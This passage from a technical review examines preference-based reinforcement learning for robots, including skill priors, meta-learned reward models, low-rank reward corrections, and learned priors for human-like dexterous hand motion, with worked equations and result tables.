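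But SkiP's labels could not have made up for the random actions in the last two datasets. Practically every trajectory contains some, and if each action has a 25% chance of being random, only about 6% of ten-step skills have none ($0.75^{10} = 0.056$). Giving some trajectories more weight than others helps only if some of them are good. SkiP's own dataset suited its method unusually well because half the trajectories were entirely clean.

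If a task reward is available, it can also do the filtering that SkiP did with its 120 preference labels. Lee, Bae and colleagues' method lets the robot practise on training tasks, then refines its skills using the attempts that earned the most task reward. With 25% random actions, it completed 3.42 subtasks. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Anakewat, Osa and Harada, 2026) weights a skill autoencoder with the same exponential formula as SkiP, but uses recorded rewards to estimate how much better a segment is than what usually follows from that state, and takes this estimate as the score.

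### Learning the skills from comparisons

SkiP copies its skills from demonstrations and uses preferences only to decide how much each one counts. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) learns the skills from the comparisons themselves. Its example is a crowd of users who want different things, such as different running speeds, but all dislike unsafe behaviour. An encoder infers a code for what each user wants from a batch of that user's comparisons. A policy then learns to behave as each code requires, which gives a set of skills that differ in their goals but are all fairly safe. For a new task, a second policy picks among these skills to maximise only the task reward.

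To compare the two forms of preference prior, Lin and Brown also trained one reward model on everyone's comparisons and added its score to the task reward with equal weight. Across six simulated environments, training on this sum earned 82% of the task reward of a method that knew the true safety rule, while the two versions of the skill method earned 92% and 93%. All of these methods cut safety violations to 5% or less of the level under the task reward alone.

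The sum had trouble because the reward model learned people's goals along with their caution. If most users had asked for a slow robot, the model also penalised speed on a new task that needed it. When one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, the sum's average results worsened by at least 0.1 on the paper's normalised scales, compared with less than 0.02 for the skills. In two of the six environments, however, the sum earned more task reward than the skills did, with no safety violations.

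These results are better evidence of transfer than SkiP's, because some test goals weren't used in the comparisons. But the averages also include goals that were, and a script again produced the labels. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, the robots became less safe, which matters for anyone who plans to collect labels from real people.

### What SkiP could reuse

SkiP used the same 120 extraction labels for all six kitchen tasks, so its weighted skills count as a preference prior. It is less clear whether the tasks were new. At least one was not, because the expert trajectories included opening the microwave, which was also one of the simplest test tasks.

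The arm and the kitchen never changed, and both the skills and the classifier are tied to that arm's joints.

Most of the labelling also had to be repeated, because SkiP trains its second reward model from scratch for every task. If each of the six tasks needed between 300 and 1,000 comparisons, the total would be between 1,920 and 6,120 labels, of which the 120 reusable ones make up between 2% and 6%.

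## 2022: reward models pre-trained on earlier tasks

SkiP reused its skills but trained a new reward model from scratch for every task. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) reused the reward model. They trained it on comparisons from tasks the robot had already learned, so that a new task would need far fewer comparisons. PEBBLE had used up to 50,000 scripted comparisons on a single Meta-World task.

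The preference prior here is a set of starting weights for the reward model. The pre-trained model only has to score a new task well after a few training steps on new comparisons, not before.

### Choosing the starting weights

Hejna and Sadigh find these weights with MAML, a general method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Ordinary pre-training would look for the weights with the lowest total loss on the earlier tasks. MAML looks for the weights with the lowest total loss after a training step on each task:

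$$\min_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i),\; D_i'\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the starting weights, $N$ is the number of earlier tasks, $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\alpha$ is a step size. $D_i$ and $D_i'$ are two batches of 32 comparisons from task $i$. The inner step, inside the brackets, adapts the weights to one task using $D_i$. The outer step then changes $\psi$ to lower the adapted weights' loss on $D_i'$.

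In a simplified example, a reward model has a single weight $\psi$ and there are two earlier tasks. To keep the arithmetic short, $4\psi^2$ replaces the preference loss for task A and $(\psi - 10)^2$ replaces it for task B, so the best weights are 0 and 10. Ordinary pre-training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives a weight of 2.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the inner step for task A moves the weight from 2 to 0.4, and the inner step for task B moves it from 2 to 3.6. The loss is then 0.64 on task A, which is almost solved, and 40.96 on task B, which is still far from solved.

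The outer step calculates how changing the starting weight would affect those remaining losses. At the adapted weight of 0.4, task A's loss rises by 3.2 per unit of weight, and at 3.6, task B's loss falls by 12.8 per unit. But raising the starting weight by 1 raises the adapted weight by only 0.2 on task A and 0.8 on task B, because the inner step cancels part of the change. The overall slope is $3.2 \times 0.2 - 12.8 \times 0.8 = -9.6$. With an outer step size of 0.1, the starting weight rises from 2 to 2.96. Further outer steps bring it to 8.

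| Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Loss on A after one step | Loss on B after one step | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ordinary pre-training) | 80 | 0.64 | 40.96 | 41.6 |
| 8 (MAML) | 260 | 10.24 | 2.56 | 12.8 |

The MAML weight is much worse before adapting and much better afterwards. It is close to task B's best weight because task B's loss is shallow, so one gradient step covers only a fifth of the distance to the best weight on task B, compared with four-fifths on task A.

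### Why the model goes back to the start

On a new task, the robot alternates between practising and asking questions, as in PEBBLE. Unlike PEBBLE, Hejna and Sadigh's method resets the reward model to its pre-trained weights whenever a new batch of answers arrives, then adapts it to all the comparisons collected so far on the task. Adaptation runs for up to 40 steps, stopping early if the model predicts 95% of the answers correctly. If the model is still below 95% after 40 steps, training continues with an ordinary optimiser.

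MAML chose the starting weights so that a few steps from them would work, but this doesn't guarantee that steps from other weights will. Suppose the first answers on a new task make it look like task A, so the weight moves from 8 to 1.6, and later answers show that the task is like task B. One more step from 1.6 reaches only 3.28, with a loss of 45, whereas one step from 8 would have reached 8.4, with a loss of 2.6. Early answers can easily mislead in this way because they are based on the clumsy movements of an untrained policy.

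Hejna and Sadigh also tried a version that kept training from its latest weights instead of resetting them. It generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the version with resets. Both versions started from the same MAML weights, so this result supports resetting but doesn't show that MAML beats ordinary pre-training.

### Six new tasks with a twentieth of the labels

The main experiment used ten earlier Meta-World tasks and six unseen ones. For each unseen task, Hejna and Sadigh allowed a twentieth of the largest number of comparisons PEBBLE had used, and ran every method with five random seeds.

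| Unseen task | Comparisons allowed |
|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 |
| Door Close | 200 |
| Door Unlock | 500 |
| Button Press | 500 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 |

The pre-trained model led to success rates near 100% on almost all of these tasks. On every task except Button Press, the resulting policy eventually matched one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE couldn't learn a useful policy from so few comparisons. On Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, the pre-trained model did nearly as well with half as many comparisons.

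However, the pre-training used far more labels than it saved. Each of the ten tasks came in 25 variations, with objects in different places, and each variation supplied 6,000 comparisons. A script with access to the true reward labelled all 1.5 million. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano's contractors needed, people would take between 1,250 and 2,080 hours.

This labelling effort matters less if the earlier tasks already have written reward functions, because a program can then label any number of old segments without human input. If an earlier task has only a trained policy, Hejna and Sadigh suggest labelling segments from that policy as preferred over segments from another task's policy.

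In a smaller test with a simulated running robot, Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained the reward model on ten target speeds and tested it on 1.5 metres per second. The model needed only about 100 comparisons to learn this speed, while PEBBLE performed far worse even with 1,000. The transfer was easy, though, because the training speeds included 1.25 and 1.75.

### Results on a real arm

Hejna and Sadigh also used a Franka Panda, a common research arm, for two tasks. In one, the arm had to move its gripper to an unknown point, and in the other it had to push a block to an unknown point. They trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on the real arm. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end, in metres:

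| Task and goal | Pre-trained reward model | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| Reach, second goal | 0.056 | 0.129 |
| Push block, first goal | 0.188 | 0.280 |
| Push block, second goal | 0.056 | 0.173 |

The pre-trained model finished closer to the goal every time, but all four averages fall outside the limits Hejna and Sadigh set for success, which were 2.5 cm for a reach and 5 cm for a push. Results for the first block goal also varied widely, with a spread of 0.175 metres around an average of 0.188 metres.

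The "new task" in each case was only a new goal position. For reaching, the reward model had already trained on 75 other positions. The results therefore show that a policy trained with an adapted reward model can still work when moved from simulation to a real arm, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

### Questions that people cannot answer

Because the method needed so few comparisons, Hejna and Sadigh could ask a real person to make them. One user, who already knew the benchmarks and this kind of learning, trained policies for four simulated tasks. The limit was 64 comparisons for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. For the door task, the user trained two policies with the new method and two with PEBBLE in about an hour.

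Like Christiano's method, the algorithm has the user compare the pairs of clips on which three reward models' predictions differ most. The two clips in such a pair often looked identical to a person because they differed only slightly in the arm's joints. Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip these questions, though skipped questions still counted toward the limit. For the window and door tasks, they also picked half of the questions at random.

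Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, explain why this happens. Suppose three reward models estimate the difference in score between two clips, with errors of −1, 0 and +1. If the clips are equally good, the models give the first clip a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of winning. If the first clip is better by 4 points, they give it a 95%, 98% and 99% chance. The same errors now barely change the predictions, so the algorithm is more likely to ask about the equal pair. The proof assumes that the errors are equally large for every clip, which may not hold for unfamiliar behaviour. On four simulated walking and running tasks, a scripted teacher that couldn't rank clips of similar quality could rank only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by disagreement.

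Real people have the same trouble. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave people 100 questions per run about a simulated walking robot. When the algorithm chose pairs by disagreement, people answered 53% of the questions, and 67% of those answers agreed with the true reward. When a method that favours clearly different clips chose the pairs, the figures were 63% and 87%. This method learns to place distinguishable clips far apart on a kind of map, then picks pairs partly by distance.

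However, easy questions aren't always best. When the same researchers picked only the pairs most likely to be clear, success at turning a dial fell from 78% to 61%. They suspect the questions had become too similar.

Wrong answers harm training most when there are few answers in total. In another test by Hejna and Sadigh, four people each gave 48 answers to train a simulated arm to reach a point. The pre-trained model beat PEBBLE for all four, but its performance began to decline when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

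Pre-training made some questions easier to answer. On the window and door tasks, the user skipped fewer questions and gave more accurate answers with the pre-trained model than with PEBBLE. The pre-trained reward already encouraged the arm to go to the object, so a late question might compare a closed window with an open one. PEBBLE's questions at the same stage showed two similar arm positions.

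Another way to help is to tell people what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, 12 people compared clips of a simulated arm carrying coffee. Some questions came with a note naming the feature the robot was unsure about, such as its distance from a person. The notes made the questions easier to answer and the learned reward more accurate, but participants didn't reliably prefer them, and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature. In simulation, the benefit could fade after the first few questions, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

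### When the prior gets in the way

The door task also showed a drawback of pre-training. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress that way. The pre-trained reward instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh call this over-regularisation, meaning that the prior kept the new reward too close to what had worked on earlier tasks. The success rate doesn't measure whether the robot uses the handle, though somebody who cares about the door might well prefer that it did.

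They expect a bigger problem with tasks that are very different from the earlier ones, where they think a reward model trained from scratch would probably do better than an adapted one.

The method also requires all tasks to have the same state space and action space. The goal and the physics of the objects can change, but each input to the reward model must mean the same thing in every task, so the starting weights can't transfer to a robot with a different body.

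*One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It treats each user as a task and learns shared starting weights for a reward model, which can then adapt to each user's preferences from a few comparisons.

### Learning a new style without forgetting the task

Hejna and Sadigh wanted the reward model to move on to a new task, so it didn't matter if the model forgot an old one. Forgetting is a serious problem when the robot must keep doing the same job but in a different way. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *FLoRA*, using 200 scripted comparisons to teach a simulated arm that could already close a drawer to approach from the right.

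When Marta and colleagues retrained all the reward model's weights on these comparisons, it gave high scores only to a narrow range of behaviour. The arm learned to avoid the left side, but it might then push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. They call this "catastrophic reward forgetting". A few hundred comparisons about style cover only a small part of what the robot can do, and retraining on them can change the scores for the rest of its behaviour.

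Their solution is to freeze the original weights and learn a small correction. If $W_0$ is the weight matrix of one layer and $x$ is the layer's input, the new output is

$$h = W_0 x + c\,BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices and $c$ sets the size of the correction. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. With a rank of 16, $A$ is 16 by 256 and $B$ is 256 by 16, so together they have 8,192, an eighth as many. The correction can respond to only 16 combinations of the layer's inputs, which makes it harder to overfit a small dataset. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the original scores.

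Even with the weights frozen, the scores can change, because the correction can outweigh the original output. On a simulated running robot, a larger $c$ gave more of the new style and less of the original task.

Marta and colleagues compared this method, FLoRA, with retraining all the weights and with a version that also retrained on the original comparisons. The table shows average returns on three simulated arm tasks over five seeds. The style score penalises time on the left, so the best possible score is zero.

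| Task and new comparisons | FLoRA: task / style | All weights: task / style | With original comparisons: task / style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 200 | 3,576 / −94 | 2,971 / −18 | 2,432 / −29 |
| Drawer, 400 | 4,622 / −3.9 | 3,412 / −10.7 | 3,663 / −3.0 |
| Button, 200 | 1,044 / −13 | 210 / −22 | 1,035 / −4.9 |
| Button, 400 | 1,825 / −4.4 | 1,290 / −7.4 | 1,638 / −11.9 |
| Button behind wall, 200 | 1,134 / −14 | 393 / −18 | 952 / −6.6 |
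| Button behind wall, 400 | 1,645 / −13.4 | 727 / −4.9 | 1,392 / −6.1 |

FLoRA preserved more of the original task performance in every row, but it didn't always learn the style best. On the drawer with 200 comparisons, retraining all the weights gave a much better style score, and the difference in task return was small compared with the variation between seeds. The results favour FLoRA more clearly on the button with 200 comparisons, where full retraining did worse on both measures and lost most of the original task performance.

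Marta and colleagues describe full retraining as similar to Hejna and Sadigh's approach. But the reward models in this experiment had each been trained on a single task, so the results don't show whether weights chosen by MAML across many tasks would forget as badly.

They also trained policies in simulation for two real robots. A Franka arm had to close a drawer slowly, after training with 200 comparisons about speed. Over six attempts, it pushed the drawer in by an average of 2.58 cm with FLoRA, 1.40 cm with SURF (which generates extra labels from confident predictions), and 0.05 cm with full retraining. FLoRA was also the slowest, at 1.8 cm per second. None of the methods closed the drawer completely, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

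The other robot was Spot, a four-legged machine that had to follow a person while staying on their right. After 100 comparisons, it came within half a metre of the correct position in 13 of 20 attempts with FLoRA, 15 with SURF and 2 with full retraining. But SURF triggered Spot's collision avoidance in 8 attempts, compared with 2 for FLoRA. Full retraining missed the correct position by 0.61 metres on average, almost the same as FLoRA's 0.59, so many of its failures were probably just outside the half-metre limit.

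A script answered the questions in all these experiments, and in the simulated benchmarks it deliberately answered about 10% of them wrongly. For the real robots, Marta and colleagues report that answering the questions themselves instead of using the script made no difference. Staying to the right and moving slowly are easy to measure, so this result is weak evidence about preferences that are harder to write down.

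The three simulated arm tasks used the same style rule, to keep off the left side. Marta and colleagues still trained a separate correction for each task, using 200 or 400 new comparisons per correction.

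## 2023: one reward model for human-like hand motion across many tasks

Two years before FLoRA, Ding and colleagues tried to learn a style once and reuse it, with no separate correction for each task. They trained a single reward model, which they called a "universal human prior", on people's judgements of which robot hand moved more like a person's. They then applied it to new tasks without collecting new comparisons.

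Ding and colleagues wanted human-like motion partly because people may feel unsafe next to a robot whose fingers twist round each other, and may doubt that it can do its job. They also expected such motion to save energy and protect the joints. Meixner, Carl and colleagues add in *Towards Unifying Human Likeness* that people find it easier to anticipate a robot that moves as they do.

The method assumes that whether a hand's motion looks human depends mainly on how its finger joints move relative to each other, and little on the task, such as what the hand is holding or where the arm is carrying it. If so, a comparison of two hands opening a bottle is also evidence about how a hand should catch a ball.

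*BiDex-100* (2026), a benchmark of more than 100 simulated tasks for two robot hands, gives this some support. The hands have 44 joints between them, but eight patterns of joints moving together account for 80% of the variation in posture across 8,080 demonstrations, so different tasks do share a fairly small set of hand shapes. But a shape that is natural for one task may be odd for another. People hold a pen between the thumb and fingertips, but would look strange trying to catch a ball that way. A score based only on the joints has to rate that grip the same in both tasks.

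### Four rounds of comparisons

The 20 tasks came from Bi-DexHands, a set of tasks for the simulated Shadow Hand that Chen, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They matched the tasks to skills that children develop at different ages, such as pushing a block at five or six months and lifting a cup at twelve months. Standard algorithms learned many of these tasks one at a time but mostly failed when a single policy had to learn several or adapt quickly to a new one. Ding and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task and shared only the reward model.

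Each round went as follows.

1. Ten policies per task trained from different random seeds, for 20,000 episodes in the first round and another 5,000 in each later round.
2. The researchers recorded five trajectories from each saved version of a policy. In the first round they kept only versions that could complete the task, which gave about 12,300 trajectories. Later rounds gave about 4,100 each.
3. Five people watched pairs of videos of the same task and chose the more human-like one, or answered "not sure". They judged 1,000 pairs per round, at 10 to 20 seconds each.
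4. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, starting from its weights in the previous round.
5. The next round's policies trained with the new reward model's score added to the task reward.

Four rounds add up to about 4,000 comparisons, or 11 to 22 hours of human work. Hejna and Sadigh's pre-training had used 1.5 million scripted comparisons.

People can only choose among motions that the policies produce, and policies trained from different seeds tended to settle on the same few. Ding and colleagues therefore added a loss that favours variety. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of existing policies, it is

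$$l_d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{-1}{1 + \log \pi_i(a \mid s)}\right]$$

If an existing policy $\pi_i$ gives the new policy's action a log-probability of −3, the loss term is 0.5. At −11 it is 0.1, so the new policy lowers its loss by choosing actions that the existing policies rarely take. This holds only for log-probabilities below −1, because the denominator changes sign at −1. On a task of passing an object from one hand to the other, the average distance between trajectories rose from 53.0 to 58.7 while success stayed at 85%. Success went up on two other tasks. A bonus for random actions, the usual way to get variety, lowered success on all three.

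After watching the first videos, the researchers dropped three tasks that were too hard for the policies: swinging a cup, lifting a kettle and closing a door that swings outwards. The cup task also showed a limit of learning from comparisons, because no policy swung the cup in a human-like way and so people had no good example to choose.

### Eight frames of one hand

The reward model scores one hand at a time. Its input is the hand's 24 joint positions and 20 commands over eight consecutive frames, or 352 numbers covering about a third of a second of video. A policy for a two-handed task receives more than 400 numbers at every step, including the object's position and the forces on the fingertips. Ding and colleagues left these out of the reward model's input so that the input would mean the same thing in every task and the model could be trained with fewer comparisons.

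The labellers watched whole attempts, because the tasks were short and a fragment would have been hard to judge. A sliding window then cut each attempt into overlapping eight-frame samples. A 100-step attempt gives 93 samples, and 1,000 comparisons gave between 100,000 and 200,000 labelled samples. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to these samples.

Every sample takes the label of its whole video. If someone rejects a video because the fingers cross at the end, the ordinary motion before that also counts as worse. With enough videos these errors may average out, since ordinary motion appears in preferred videos too, but the labels on the 100,000 samples come from only 1,000 human choices.

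### Adding the score to the task reward

During tuning, the reward at each step is

$$\tilde r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha \cdot c \cdot r_{\text{HF}}$$

where $r_{\text{HF}}$ is the reward model's score, $c$ is the size of the average task reward so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference. The reward model's last layer keeps its score between −1 and 1.

Take $\alpha = 0.2$, a value that Ding and colleagues used, and a task whose reward averages 0.5 per step. Two hands hold an object equally well and both earn 0.5. If the reward model gives the natural grip 0.9 and the twisted grip −0.6, the totals are

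$$0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.59 \qquad 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.44$$

On a task whose reward averages 50, the totals would be 59 and 44, so the preference has the same relative weight in both tasks. A bonus of at most 0.2 would hardly matter next to a reward of 50. When the researchers varied the scaling on a few tasks, using $c$ with a small $\alpha$ usually gave higher success.

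However, $c$ measures the size of the task reward, not how much of it depends on success. The catching reward falls off gradually with distance, so a near miss also gets some reward. Suppose a twisted catch gets 0.55 and a graceful near miss gets 0.45. With the same scores as before, the catch totals 0.49 and the miss totals 0.54, so the policy learns the near miss instead of the catch.

The usual objective for language models hurt task performance far more. It maximises the preference score at each step minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy before tuning, and it leaves out the task reward. With $\beta$ at 20, this raised the preference score on three tasks, but the task reward stayed very low. Larger values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

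With a language model, people judge the answer, so the reward model's score covers the task. The hand's reward model has no information about the object. Only the KL penalty protects what the policy has already learned, and it measures how much the actions have changed, not whether the change makes the hand drop something. At $\beta = 20$, raising the score from −1 to 1 would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 0.1 per step. If commands vary randomly around an average, that divergence could shift one joint's average by almost half a standard deviation at every step, which might loosen a grip.

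### What the labellers preferred

To test the result, the labellers compared videos of the tuned and original policies, with 500 trials for each row below. The last column excludes "not sure" answers.

| Test | Tuned preferred | Original preferred | Not sure | Tuned, among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 training tasks, after round one | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 53% |
| 17 training tasks, after round four | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 73% |
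| Four unseen tasks, after round four | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 66% |

After one round, the tuned policy's advantage was small enough to be chance. By the fourth round, it was clear on both the training tasks and the unseen ones. People chose the original policy about 13% of the time on both sets of tasks. On unseen tasks, they chose the tuned policy less often and said "not sure" more often, so the prior's effect was harder to notice on a new task but no more likely to be harmful.

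The large share of "not sure" answers is partly due to the instructions, which told people to choose only if they saw a significant difference. Even so, people looking for a difference found no clear one in more than half of the trials.

The effect varied a lot between tasks. For taking the cap off a pen, people preferred the tuned policy in 74% of trials and never preferred the original. For passing an object between hands, they preferred the tuned policy in 55% of trials and the original in 3%. These two tasks accounted for about a third of the overall advantage, but without them the tuned policies would still have won 69% of decided trials. For grasping and placing an object, the original was slightly ahead. Most tasks had fewer than 30 trials, so their individual results are rough.

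The tuned policies had also trained for longer, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra training. On the unseen tasks, tuning took 20,000 episodes, and Ding and colleagues don't describe a control trained for the same number of extra episodes on the task reward alone.

### The cost in task success

After tuning, the average success rate fell from 0.55 to 0.47 on the training tasks and from 0.48 to 0.47 on the unseen tasks. Ding and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between completing the task and moving like a person.

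One entry inflates the loss. For ShadowHand, a task in which a single hand turns an object, the original policy has a success of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.94. This can't be an ordinary success rate, because runs that score between 0 and 1 and average 0.98 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.14. The figure probably counts successes, since one attempt can include several. The Shadow Hand reward code in *Isaac Gym* (2021), the simulator Bi-DexHands is built on, keeps a count of this kind. Without ShadowHand, average success falls from 0.53 to 0.48, a loss of about 5 points. Success also varied widely between the ten seeds, so that loss has a standard error of roughly 3 points if the runs are independent.

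A trade-off would suggest that the tasks with the biggest gain in style had the biggest loss in success. The results for individual tasks look different:

| Task | Tuned preferred | Original preferred | Success before tuning | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cap off a pen | 74% | 0% | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Pass an object between hands | 55% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Push a block | 48% | 7% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
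| Catch an object underarm | 18% | 11% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Grasp and place an object | 26% | 29% | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Across the 16 tasks with usable figures, those that gained most in preference tended to lose least in success, with a correlation of about +0.6. The labellers may have been partly judging competence, since a hand that fumbles also looks less human. Alternatively, tuning may have worked on some tasks and not on others.

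*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) combines two rewards without a fixed weight. For example, a reward for walking like a human could stop a robot from finding a faster gait. The paper's method, HEPO, maximises $J + H$, where $J$ is the expected task reward and $H$ the expected reward for style or other hints, provided that the policy does at least as well at the task as a second policy trained on $H$ alone. In practice, the algorithm maximises $(1+\lambda)J + H$. It raises $\lambda$ while the main policy is worse at the task than the second one and lowers it when the main policy is better. HEPO did better than standard training on established benchmarks. The tests included the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks, where $H$ was the benchmark's own detailed reward, which already guides the hand towards the goal.

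HEPO's constraint would do little for a human-likeness score, because a policy trained only on that score would probably ignore the object, and almost any policy would beat it at the task. EIPO, an earlier method that Lee and colleagues discuss, requires the policy to do at least as well as one trained on the task reward alone. That would suit a preference prior better, because the goal would be the most natural motion that doesn't lower success.

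### Torque and energy penalties

If human-like motion mostly means saving energy, an engineer could penalise energy directly and skip the comparisons. Ding and colleagues tested this on four tasks with two penalties, each scaled to the size of the task reward. One penalty grew with the square of the torque at each joint, and the other with torque times joint speed, which is mechanical power.

| Task | Original success | With reward model | With penalties |
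|---|---|---|---|
| Catch from overarm to underarm | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pass an object between hands | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Take the cap off a pen | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The penalties did as well as the reward model on the first two tasks but worse on the two cap tasks, where the hand has to grip and apply force. The penalties made the fingers stiff, and the hand tried to twist the bottle cap with its fingers almost straight. On the other tasks, some fingers still twisted or stretched oddly.

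Ding and colleagues tried only one setting of the penalties, and a policy trained with weaker ones might still have turned the bottle cap. But the policies penalized directly for energy use did not look human, which counts against their explanation of the prior, that human-like motion approximates low energy use and a few similar principles.

### How universal was the prior?

The same five people trained the reward model and judged the results, so the test shows that the model learned what they meant by "human-like". Other people might disagree with them, and the five sometimes disagreed with each other.

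The labellers could have meant many things by "human-like". Meixner and colleagues computed 11 published measures of human-likeness for two-armed tasks such as cutting and pouring, on three humanoid robots. Measures built on the same idea, such as two based on the natural height of the elbow, agreed closely. But measures of smoothness, of the directions in which an arm can easily move, and of the way joint speeds combine were largely unrelated to the others. If labellers are asked only which video looks more human, one who cares about smoothness and one who cares about posture could rank the same two videos differently.

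The four unseen tasks closely resembled the training tasks. Three of them tested a new object more than a new task, since two were catching tasks from the training set with a pen as the object and one was the grasp-and-place task with an egg. In the fourth, two hands had to throw and catch two balls side by side. Both the tuned and the original policies failed at it every time, and people preferred the tuned policy only for the way it threw. The best result was for catching a pen side by side, where people preferred the tuned policy in 33% of trials and the original in 9%. For the egg, the figures were 21% and 15%, a difference too small to be conclusive with about 125 trials.

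Ding and colleagues also trained policies in simulation for a real Shadow Hand on an arm. The hand had to uncap a pen fixed to a table in one task and push a cube to a target in the other. They show two trials per task with the prior and two without. The policies tuned with the prior moved more smoothly and did better at both tasks, but eight trials are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers warn that tuning won't always help with the task.

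Every test, simulated or real, used the Shadow Hand. Scoring the two hands separately let the reward model work on a one-handed robot, but its input is tied to the Shadow Hand's joints, and the study didn't include mapping another hand's joints onto them. Sharing the prior across tasks is a useful result, but it was shown on only one hand design, so the prior is far from "universal".

### Human recordings instead of comparisons

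Much of the later work on natural hand motion learns from recordings of people. Ding and colleagues had avoided recordings because they require special equipment and a way to translate human joint angles into robot ones.

*Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025) first trains a base policy with rewards for following recorded human finger movements and for using little power. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) keeps the form of Ding and colleagues' sum but replaces the preference score with a bonus for staying close to a predicted human movement. The prediction comes from a network trained on human recordings to predict where a person's hand would move next. This bonus specifies a particular movement, which a preference comparison does not, so it can penalise a different movement that people would find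 equally natural.

*Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) trains a prior on the hand and the object together, rather than on the joints alone, and uses predictions of both to guide the robot without a separate reward for each task. Ding and colleagues left out the object. Including it lets the prior distinguish a good grip on a pen from a good grip on a ball, but also ties the prior more closely to the kinds of objects in the recordings.

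Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a test on other hands in *DexMani*, which Ding and colleagues had not done. They recorded people in sensor gloves unscrewing caps and rotating objects. They used the hand's shape and points of contact to compute how readily it could turn the object about each of three axes. The result is six numbers that mean the same thing for any hand.

A network then learned how people change these six numbers as they move their fingers. Its training resembles learning from comparisons, but the comparisons are synthetic. The change a person made has to score higher than random changes, reversed changes and changes from a mismatched frame of reference. When a robot practises, the network scores small variations on its next action, and the policy receives the best one as a hint. The policy is still rewarded only for the task, so it can learn to ignore a bad hint.

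The same network guided three different hands at unscrewing caps, though each hand needed its own policy. The table gives success on objects used in training, then on new ones:

| Hand | Task reward only | Human data, no hints | Human data and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Hand | 21% / 7% | 66% / 41% | 70% / 48% |
| Allegro Hand | 12% / 5% | 24% / 13% | 35% / 15% |
| XHand | 33% / 17% | 58% / 23% | 63% / 30% |

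Most of the improvement came from pre-training on human data, and the hints added between 2 and 10 points. On turning a tap, which was not in the human recordings, the hints added about one point or less over pre-training alone. A real robot hand turned the tap in one of ten attempts. Chen and colleagues measured success and smoothness but didn't ask people whether the motion looked human, so the experiment shows that a prior can transfer between hands, but not that it carries over human preferences.

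### Scoring whole humanoid robots

In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of whole-body motion. They asked 30 people to rate 1,000 five-second clips from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (completely human-like). Half the clips showed people and half showed humanoid robots. The researchers redrew every clip with the same plain computer model of a human body so that raters couldn't identify the robots by their metal shells.

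The robots still looked less human than people did. After the researchers removed five inconsistent raters, real people averaged 3.92 for walking and real robots 2.61. For jumping, people averaged 4.43 and robots 1.20. Even people didn't always look fully human, averaging only 3.13 for skiing.

Li and colleagues trained a network to predict these ratings. Its rank correlation with people's scores was 0.68, compared with at most 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025. This gap suggests caution about using such models to label human-likeness. The network could also score a robot it was not trained on, because the shared body model gives every robot the same joints. It predicted 4.25 for the XPeng IRON, close to the 4.36 that people gave. This result is encouraging but covers only one robot. Li and colleagues only propose using the network as a reward.

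*HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well a simulated humanoid copies recorded human movements. The usual measure, the average error in the joint angles, can be low even when the robot's feet slide across the floor. Liu, Qi and colleagues therefore went back to comparisons and trained a reward model, HumanScore, on people's choices between two robots attempting the same movement.

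Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics labelled 6,000 pairs of clips. Liu and colleagues doubled these to 12,000 by mirroring left and right, which adds training data but no new human choices. The labellers first checked whether either robot fell or lost its balance. If neither did, they considered jitter, foot sliding, consistency of movement and naturalness, in that order. This procedure put competence before style, whereas Ding and colleagues' labellers may have mixed the two.

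| | Ding and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
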